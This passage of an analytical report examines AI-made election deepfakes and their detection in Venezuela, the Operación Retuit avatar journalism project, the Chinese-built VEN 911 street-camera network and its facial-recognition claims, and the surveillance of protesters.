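| September | The actor Will Smith posing with a Venezuelan flag | Image |
| October | Maduro and Elvis Amoroso, head of the electoral council, arranging the fraud | Audio |
| December | Machado and González posing with guns | Images |
| December | González getting off a plane with Donald Trump | Image |

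At a panel discussion, Adrián González, the director of Cazadores de Fake News, also recalled false recordings of Machado and Edmundo González from the weeks before the vote (Márquez Castellanos, 2025).

Most of the audio and video in the table would embarrass the government, but disinformation as a whole mostly targeted the opposition. At the same panel, Valentina Gil of EsPaja, another Venezuelan fact-checking project, said that Machado and González were the main targets, and that the government's side mostly produced falsehoods and was seldom the subject of them. One possible reason for the difference is that Machado's enemies could edit years of her real speeches, while people who wanted to hear Maduro confess to fraud had to fabricate a recording.

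The best-documented detection case is the recording in which a voice like Maduro's offers money and a house to whoever kills the most young protesters. It was more believable because Maduro really had warned of "a bloodbath and a civil war" if the opposition won. Postiglione and Subrahmanian, in *Nicolás Maduro sobre baño de sangre*, ran the recording through seven detection programs at Northwestern University, and six rated it more likely real than fake. The language and background noise may have caused these errors. Two analysts noticed that the voice stayed suspiciously clear through heavy noise and lacked the normal rise and fall of speech.

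The most convincing evidence came from the picture, which was from a real video Maduro had posted on X. The sound had been replaced. In the original, according to a user-written note in the Birdwatch Archive (2024) that cites Cazadores de Fake News, Maduro hears about two young detainees allegedly paid to cause disturbances. Finding the source video was therefore a better test than six of the seven programs.

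Cazadores de Fake News identified the Machado video as fake from its mismatched lip movements, abnormal blinking and wrongly stressed words. These clues only help with poor fakes, and they have become less useful as the software has improved. The group traced the pictures with guns to X's image generator. Debunking did not always end a story. Cotejo had debunked the Maduro–Amoroso call in October, but Colombiacheck (2024) still published a check of it on 21 November.

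### How few there were

AI fakes made up a small part of the false material about the election. Chequeado's *Elecciones en Venezuela 2024* (2024) covers 150 fact-checks of 230 posts and identifies only the defence minister's audio as AI-made. Cazadores de Fake News lists about 70 hoaxes about Machado in 2024 and mentions AI in two. The larger Chequeado study found 217 AI-made falsehoods in nine countries that year, and about 50 of them (23 percent) concerned elections. Most of those were about the American election, so fewer than 25 can have been about Venezuela's.

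The most popular fakes were much simpler. A selfie supposedly taken by an election worker, with screens in the background showing González ahead, got 21.5 million views on X, but the person in it did not work for the electoral council. An edited video in which Maduro seemed to admit that he would lose got 6.8 million views. Another video, checked by PolitiFact, was said to show men stealing ballot boxes, but they were carrying air-conditioning units. In June 2024 someone added writing to the blank whiteboard behind Machado so that she appeared to be lecturing in favour of privatisation. The armed forces' operational command tweeted doctored material from the same hoax.

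Diario de los Andes (2024) listed the five most common false narratives around the vote, which included invented polls, forged documents and rumours about Edmundo González's health, but not deepfakes. Adrián González agreed that AI had not had much impact that year. Fact-checkers can miss recordings that people forward privately on WhatsApp, so the true number of deepfakes is certainly higher than the number they found. But putting a new caption on an old video is free, takes a minute and involves no synthetic voice that could be detected.

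The tally sheets were the most important real evidence that anyone dismissed as fake. Jorge Rodríguez, the head of Maduro's campaign, alleged ordinary forgery rather than AI, citing supposed problems with signatures and errors in the records. Caracas Chronicles' *Debunking Chavista Allegations Against the Opposition’s Proof of Electoral Victory* (2024) rebuts these claims. Two months after the vote, Rodríguez played recordings in which González seemed to accept defeat. González's lawyer called them forged, according to Primicias' *Esto dicen los supuestos de audios de Edmundo González Urrutia* (2024). It is unclear whether they were, and there is no finding that AI was involved.

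### Operación Retuit

Two weeks after the election, independent journalists began using avatars to protect themselves. Connectas, a journalism organisation based in Colombia, introduced Operación Retuit ("Operation Retweet") on 13 August 2024. Its two avatar presenters were called "La Chama" and "El Pana", Venezuelan slang for "the girl" and "the friend".

Reporters in Venezuela gathered the news, often anonymously and sometimes in hiding. Their outlets checked it and shared it through two alliances, Venezuela Vota and La Hora de Venezuela. The project condensed the news into scripts for short videos, which the avatars presented on social media. Caracas Chronicles' *Venezuelan Journalists Use AI to Report Quality News Without Getting Caught* says the first episode covered deaths and arrests at the protests, a possible meeting between Maduro and three other Latin American presidents, and the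 economy.

In that episode, the avatars also told viewers "we are not real", according to Colombia One's *Venezuela’s Journalists Adopt AI Avatars to Avoid Censorship*. House of News had used the same kind of technology to pass off an invented newsroom as a foreign one. Operación Retuit hid the names of individual reporters, but viewers knew which outlets were behind the stories and could judge those outlets by their record.

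A dozen is the best figure for the number of Venezuelan newsrooms that took part at the launch, though reports differ, partly because they count different things. Reuters mentions a dozen independent outlets in Venezuela. Global Voices' *Venezuelans use AI avatars and Instagram Live to fight back Maduro's repression* gives the same number, including El Pitazo, Efecto Cocuyo, Tal Cual and Runrunes, and adds about a hundred international media outlets in 13 countries. Bragança's Brazilian undergraduate thesis, *Uso de inteligência artificial na cobertura jornalística política em ambientes autoritários* (2025), refers to more than 20 associated outlets.

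Reporters still inside Venezuela were the ones who needed the protection of an avatar. Carlos Huertas, the director of Connectas, told Reuters that the project gave its news an AI "face" because the journalists still out reporting were in much greater danger. Staff in Colombia and editors at foreign media could have read the news on camera without much danger of arrest, though some may have had relatives to worry about. For a reporter in Caracas, an avatar removes only the risk that an official or a neighbour will recognise their face or voice in a video.

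An avatar does little to reduce the other risks. Reporters still have to go to protests, call sources and carry phones through police checkpoints. The police can also arrest them for earlier work under their own names, or because an informer reported them. According to Reporters Without Borders, at least ten journalists had been arrested between mid-June and early September, and eight were still in prison, on charges that included terrorism. An avatar also cannot get around a blocked website. The authorities had blocked more than 50 digital outlets, and on 8 August Maduro ordered a ten-day block of X.

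Bragança relays Connectas's own claim that the project's estimated audience grew from 6 million to 41 million in the first two months, during which 78 media outlets in 18 countries carried 528 pieces. But the avatars, La Chama and El Pana, appeared in only 15 episodes, so most of those pieces must have been ordinary articles, and the growth may owe more to the number of partners than to the avatars. The audience figures are also estimates rather than counts of people who watched.

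There is no comparable evidence that the avatars made journalists safer. Showing this would require comparing arrests among journalists who took part with arrests among similar journalists who did not, and nobody has published such a comparison. It is still reasonable to think the avatars helped a little, since journalists who do not appear on screen are harder to identify.

Bragança analysed all 15 episodes, which date from August and September 2024, and found that the presenters spoke in an openly partisan tone, with irony, slang and explicit judgements about the government. Using avatars makes it safer to speak like this, but the tone could put off viewers who wanted neutral news. Bragança calls these episodes the first season, and it is unclear whether Connectas has made a second.

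### Boat strikes and the capture of Maduro

In September 2025 Donald Trump posted a video of an American strike on a boat that he said was carrying drugs from Venezuela. Freddy Ñáñez, Venezuela's communications minister, suggested that the video was AI-generated and cited an answer from Google's chatbot Gemini as support. The footage was real, and the United States went on to carry out many more strikes. A chatbot's answer is poor evidence of whether a video is real, given that six purpose-built detectors had been wrong about the Maduro audio a year earlier.

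Confirmed fakes from this period include TikTok videos in which Delcy Rodríguez, then vice-president, seemed to ban the dollar. Cazadores de Fake News identified them as AI-made, according to El Público TV's *Edmundo González tuvo que ser hospitalizado por esta razón (detalles)*. A false rumour like this can do immediate harm in Venezuela, where many people save in dollars and shops set prices in them.

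After American forces captured Maduro in January 2026, AI-made pictures of his arrest spread online within hours. Older fakes also resurfaced, including a supposed audio leak that people shared as if it were new. Briceño (2026), in *This isn't leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela*, traced it to a TikTok video from November 2025 made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

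## The VEN 911 camera network, 2013 to 2026

The government that Delcy Rodríguez took over in January 2026 also had a national network of street cameras. It dates from August 2013, four months after Maduro's election, when his interior minister, Miguel Rodríguez Torres, announced plans to install 30,000 Chinese-made cameras, most of them in Caracas, to fight crime. Venezuela had recorded 16,000 murders the year before, according to AFP's *Venezuela to install 30,000 cameras to combat crime* (2013).

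The contractor was CEIEC, a Chinese state-owned electronics exporter. Azpúrua and Puyosa, whose study is the fullest account of the network, put the contract at $1.2 billion for sixteen cities. That works out at $40,000 a camera, though the contract also required CEIEC to reorganise emergency dispatch and data analysis. The camera system was first called SIMA (Integrated Monitoring and Assistance System), with a pilot project in Petare, a poor district of eastern Caracas. It later became part of VEN 911, the national emergency-call and camera-monitoring system.

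Caracas Chronicles' *Boondoggle Chronicles* (2013) asked why there had been no public bidding, whether the cameras would survive blackouts and what would happen to privacy. In June 2025, VEN 911 had 3,920 working cameras, 13 percent of the number promised. It is unclear how much of the $1.2 billion Venezuela actually paid, or how many of the cameras CEIEC installed later broke. Global Voices' *Is China exporting its surveillance state to Venezuela?* (2021) found little official information on any of the agreements between China and Venezuela. Between 2009 and 2013, Venezuela set aside about $80 million for an earlier project, emergency centres developed with Cuba, but Azpúrua and Puyosa found no clear evidence that anyone finished them.

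### From the street to the command centre

A VEN 911 camera sends its video to a command centre, where operators watch it and can send police or an ambulance. In mid-2025 there were 26 centres: a national one, nineteen for states and six for municipalities. Cantv lays fibre-optic cable for the system. In July 2026 it was laying more than 5,600 metres in Puerto Ayacucho, a town in the far south, according to CiudadCCS's *Fibra óptica fortalece el sistema VEN 911 en Puerto Ayacucho* (2026).

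SEBIN, the civilian intelligence agency, and DGCIM, the military one, appear to have access to the video. Azpúrua and Puyosa found no law on who may use the footage or for what. Security officials told them that they keep recordings for ninety days to six months. An investigator who becomes interested in someone today can therefore look up where that person went last month, at least in places with cameras.

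Municipal cameras vary in how closely they are tied to VEN 911. Officials have discussed putting a VEN 911 monitoring room inside the Caracas mayor's office, according to Ventas de Seguridad's *They evaluate the installation of security cameras in recovered spaces of Caracas*. In Sucre, the municipality that includes Petare, Cantv installed many of the roughly 600 cameras and connected them directly to VEN 911. Chacao, a wealthy district with a mayor from outside the ruling party, has its own control room and at least 310 cameras, which the mayor and other politicians can watch on tablets. Azpúrua and Puyosa found signs that this control room coordinates with VEN 911, but no evidence of a technical link.

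National security forces can still get Chacao's footage by asking for it. A security official told Azpúrua and Puyosa anonymously that the control room has switched off cameras where DGCIM and other agencies were about to carry out raids. If the account is right, residents cannot count on the cameras to record abuse by the agents who arrest them.

The state also wants to use private cameras. Diosdado Cabello, the interior minister, said in April 2025 that "we are linked with the cameras that shopping centers have", and with those of residential complexes. "Linked" could mean that a command centre receives live video, or only that the police know which security guard to call. That November, Cabello told mayors to press businesses to point their cameras at the street.

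### CEIEC, Hikvision, Dahua and ZTE

All the main suppliers are Chinese, but the evidence for what they supply varies a good deal.

| Company | What it supplies | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CEIEC | The overall system from 2013, and vehicles with cameras on telescopic masts | Official announcements and photographs |
| Hikvision | Cameras, recorders, software and panic buttons, largely for municipalities | Photographs and the municipalities' own videos |
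| Dahua | Cameras in Caracas, Miranda and Trujillo | Photographs and researchers' observations |
| ZTE | Possibly the platform that combines data from different agencies | Mostly ZTE's product descriptions |

The opposition-run municipalities of Chacao, Baruta and El Hatillo use Hikvision equipment, and so does the ruling party's administration in central Caracas.

The US Treasury sanctioned CEIEC in 2020 for helping Maduro's government restrict the internet and carry out digital surveillance and cyber operations against its opponents. Hikvision and Dahua have been on a US export blacklist since October 2019, but that was over the surveillance of Uyghurs in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. In July 2026, Puyosa and Azpúrua wrote in *Venezuela’s Digital Repression and Surveillance System*, a fact sheet for the US Congress, that CEIEC was still operating in Venezuela.

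In their longer study, they take this as a sign that CEIEC has ways of evading sanctions, but it may not need to evade them. American sanctions mainly bind Americans and companies that depend on American banks or parts, so a Chinese state company can often keep serving Venezuela openly.

### The emergency service

The government presents VEN 911 as a service that saves lives. For the system's thirteenth anniversary in November 2026, officials said that in the past year it had handled more than three million calls and 140,000 incidents, and had provided ambulance transport or care more than 36,600 times. It had 28 sites and more workers (over 4,900) than cameras. The officials also praised its work after the June earthquakes. These figures come from Aray's article *Ven 911 alcanza más de cuatro mil 200 cámaras instaladas* (2026), which the newspaper Primicia credits to the state channel VTV.

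Nobody outside the government has checked the numbers, but there is no good reason to doubt that most of the work is of this kind. Some of the monitoring is also mundane. CiudadCCS's *Cámaras de seguridad garantizarán cumplimiento de normas en la ciudad* describes "smart cameras" in Caracas that help officials check whether residents put out their rubbish at the permitted hours. The city's mayor, Carmen Meléndez, had promised in 2025 to photograph litterers and track them down. Although the ambulance service is genuine, the cameras are not harmless, because the intelligence agencies can use the same footage.

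### Three official counts

The official camera counts are hard to reconcile. Neptalí Rodríguez, the head of VEN 911, reported 3,920 working cameras in June 2025. In December 2025 Cabello said there were about 7,000. In November 2026 VEN 911 said it had just passed 4,200, having added 187 cameras and brought 121 back into service over the previous 365 days. *VEN 9-1-1 conmemoró su XIII aniversario con balance operativo* (Morales, 2026) gives the same numbers.

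Subtracting those 308 cameras from 4,200 leaves about 3,900 a year earlier, almost exactly the June 2025 figure. The true number would have been somewhat higher if other cameras failed during the year, but about 3,100 would have had to fail for Cabello's 7,000 to be right. The earthquakes damaged fibre lines on the coast and may have disabled some cameras, but the anniversary announcement mentions no losses near that scale.

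Azpúrua and Puyosa, writing before the November count, treated the first two figures as one series and calculated growth of 78.6 percent in six months. The EU's asylum agency (EUAA) repeated this percentage, which is probably wrong as a measure of new state cameras.

The most likely explanation is that Cabello included municipal and private cameras to which the state has some access. He had already boasted of links to shopping centres. The known municipal systems are too small to explain the difference by themselves. Chacao has about 310 cameras, Los Teques 400 and El Hatillo, at the last report, 30. Even if VEN 911's own count left out all of these, more than 2,300 cameras would remain unexplained. Shopping centres and apartment blocks could easily have that many, but nobody has published a breakdown, and Cabello may have exaggerated.

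The better figure for the state's own cameras is 4,200, because it fits the earlier count and comes with details of what changed. That is one camera for every 6,400 Venezuelans, but coverage is very uneven. Chacao, with roughly 60,000 people, has one for every 200, so a protester there is far more likely to be filmed than someone in a country town.

### Facial recognition

Face recognition software finds a face in a picture, converts it into a set of numbers, and compares these with the numbers for photographs of known people. A camera that can detect faces therefore cannot identify anyone until someone connects it to a database of names and photographs. Identifying a vehicle's owner from its licence plate is much easier, since every plate has the same format and the state already keeps a register of owners.

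Los Teques, a city just outside Caracas, has the best-documented AI features. Its mayor, Farith Fraija, showed the control room in a video in October 2025. The screens displayed Hikvision software that offers facial recognition, plate recognition, people counting and heat maps of where crowds gather. A still from another of his videos shows the plate reader. After a visit in November, Cabello said "everything can be detected" with these cameras. The mayor of Chacao also says his system recognises faces and plates.

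This is good evidence that the two municipalities bought software with these functions, but weaker evidence that they use it to identify people, because Azpúrua and Puyosa describe no case in which the software matched a face to a name. A mayor who has just spent public money on cameras also has an obvious reason to advertise every feature they were sold with.

In the body of their study, Azpúrua and Puyosa call comprehensive facial recognition "uncertain" and think operators in Venezuela are less likely to be able to check passers-by against state databases in real time. Their executive summary, however, describes advanced facial recognition as already operating. The July 2026 fact sheet for Congress attributes "AI-enhanced facial recognition" to VEN 911 as a whole. Neither the summary nor the fact sheet cites a new finding that would justify the stronger claim.

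Their account of ZTE changed in a similar way. In March they wrote that the extent of ZTE's involvement was unclear, but they inferred from the company's descriptions of its "Smart City" and government cloud products that VEN 911 "may have" the ability to track people continuously and to combine video with Patria records. In July they stated as fact that ZTE had built the data layer underneath VEN 911. That may be true, given ZTE's work on the fatherland card, but the product descriptions don't show what Venezuela bought.

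Venezuela has also shown interest in Kipod, a Belarusian program that can search for a face across many cameras and detect crowds, weapons and smoke. The US has sanctioned its maker, Synesis, for software that helped the police in Belarus find protesters. Synesis demonstrated the smoke detector to officials with a picture of protests in Caracas. Venezuela's interior ministry signed a preliminary agreement with a Synesis subsidiary in 2021, and Admiral Juan Carlos Oti, then head of VEN 911, watched a demonstration in Minsk in 2023. Azpúrua and Puyosa do not know whether Venezuela bought Kipod, but the EUAA, citing their study, writes that Belarus "reportedly supplied" it.

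### Finding protesters

The police can identify a protester on video without AI, since an officer can pause the recording and ask a local informant who it is. The evidence that the government uses cameras for political purposes is therefore stronger than the evidence that it uses facial recognition, though some of the evidence for political use is weaker than it first appears.

Azpúrua and Puyosa write that Cabello acknowledged on television in July 2025 that cameras had played a key role in identifying people who protested against the disputed election result a year earlier. In the vaguer remarks they quote, he complained that protesters provoked the police and then filmed only the reaction, and added, "Now there are cameras everywhere, so behave yourselves, they're watching you". These remarks are a threat and suggest that the police use the footage, but they don't describe how the police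 identified anyone.

A few weeks later Cabello showed security-camera images of a man leaving a bag near a monument in Caracas, and said the bag contained explosives. The authorities arrested thirteen people and named María Corina Machado as one of the plot's masterminds. The video could have helped them find the man, but because it could not show who had sent him, the government relied on a filmed confession as evidence of that.

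The cameras' role in other cases is less certain. In July 2022 security forces detained activists hours after they painted opposition slogans in Chacao, and civil society groups found evidence suggesting that cameras had helped. In October 2025 SEBIN arrested the journalist Yorbin García in Isnotú, a small town with 18 new cameras, but the town was full of security agents for a religious celebration. Researchers could not confirm that the cameras played a part in his arrest.

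In the crackdown after the 2024 election, informants probably mattered more than cameras. VenApp, a phone app for complaints about water, electricity and other public services, gained a feature for reporting protests and people who had worked for the opposition. Users chose a category, such as "Disruption of public order", and the app prompted them to share their location. The app disappeared from Google's and Apple's app stores after August 2024 but continued as a website. Telegram channels also published the names, photographs and addresses of supposed opponents of the government.

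These reports and lists fed into Operation Knock Knock, a campaign of door-to-door arrests that the government relaunched on 29 July 2024, the day after the vote. Puyosa and Azpúrua attribute 1,600 arrests to it. Security forces made propaganda videos of some arrests, using music from horror films and the slogan "No Crying". María Oropeza, an organiser for Machado's party, livestreamed agents breaking into her home with crowbars. None of this required AI, and it is unclear how many arrests began with a VenApp report, a Telegram post or a camera.

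Drones also recorded opposition rallies. At a rally in Caracas on 3 August 2024, a drone zoomed in on Machado's face as she took off a hood she had worn to avoid recognition. Delcy Rodríguez, then vice-president, posted the footage.

The clearest case of political surveillance by camera came after Maduro's fall. In January 2026, relatives of political prisoners were camping outside Zone 7, a police detention centre in Caracas, to demand the releases the government had promised. On 21 January, police put a camera on the roof of a riot-control vehicle and pointed it at the tents where the families slept and the area they used as a toilet. Officers said this was legal because the camp was in a security zone. Videos show police setting up the camera, so the evidence does not rest on officials' claims or guesses about software.

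### After Maduro's capture

American forces had captured Maduro on 3 January at Fuerte Tiuna, an army base in Caracas, and Rodríguez became acting president within hours. In February she dissolved CESPPA, an intelligence body that Maduro had created in 2013 to collect information from all the security services. Azpúrua and Puyosa called this the most significant reform of Venezuelan intelligence in over a decade.

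The change looks much smaller in their July fact sheet, which says CESPPA's functions moved to the president's office and very little else is different. SEBIN and DGCIM still exist. The move could even give Rodríguez more direct control of CESPPA's intelligence work.

The camera network has continued to grow slowly. In July 2026 the governor of Mérida opened a new VEN 911 control room in the town of El Vigía (Urbina, 2026, *Gobernador de Mérida inaugura Sala de Vigilancia y Control del Sistema VEN-911*). The next month Zulia's state government switched on 48 cameras in Maracaibo under an agreement with VEN 911 (Andrade, 2026, *Activan 48 cámaras de televigilancia en zonas estratégicas en municipios del Zulia*). Neptalí Rodríguez still headed VEN 911 that November, when it held its anniversary ceremony at Fuerte Tiuna.

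Washington wants Rodríguez to cut ties with China, but the camera network depends on Chinese equipment. If the Chinese technicians left, the cameras would keep working at first, but repairs and software updates would get harder. The network needs regular maintenance; in one year, 121 cameras had to be brought back into service.

### The iFlytek memorandum

Rodríguez also has to decide what to do about an agreement she negotiated herself. In July 2025, at a trade fair in Caracas, Venezuela signed a memorandum of understanding on AI with iFlytek, a Chinese company best known for speech recognition. The United States had blacklisted the company in 2019. Infobae's *Un informe reveló cómo Venezuela busca sumar inteligencia artificial china* (2026) describes the memorandum as the country's first known deal for Chinese AI rather than hardware alone.

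*Warning signals* (2026), a study by the Australian defence and security think tank ASPI, argues that Venezuela is "poised to quickly acquire" AI surveillance tools. It cites the memorandum, laws and institutions that could accommodate these tools, and politicians who have openly said they want them. ASPI suggests that AI could automate censorship and combine government databases into a risk profile of each citizen. This would be a much bigger change than adding a few hundred cameras, because the state already has more records than its officials can read.

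But a memorandum of understanding usually does not oblige either side to buy anything, and the uses announced for this one were civilian. ANKASAM's *China-Venezuela Artificial Intelligence Partnership* lists healthcare, education and agriculture. iFlytek vice-president Jin Lin also talked about cybersecurity and detecting false information, according to Fundación Andrés Bello (2025), a research centre on China and Latin America. In Venezuela, where people go to prison for critical WhatsApp messages, detecting "false information" could easily mean censorship.

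ASPI found no public evidence that Chinese AI systems were operating in Venezuela's surveillance apparatus, according to Cyber Daily's *Venezuela could become test case for Chinese AI surveillance, report warns* (2026). Its warning is reasonable, but "quickly" is hard to justify because the memorandum was already fourteen months old and the government depended on an American administration hostile to Chinese technology. ASPI wants Washington to make Rodríguez cancel the agreement and publish the details of Venezuela's other AI and surveillance contracts. Those contracts could show whether the interior ministry ever bought Kipod and what ZTE built for VEN 911.
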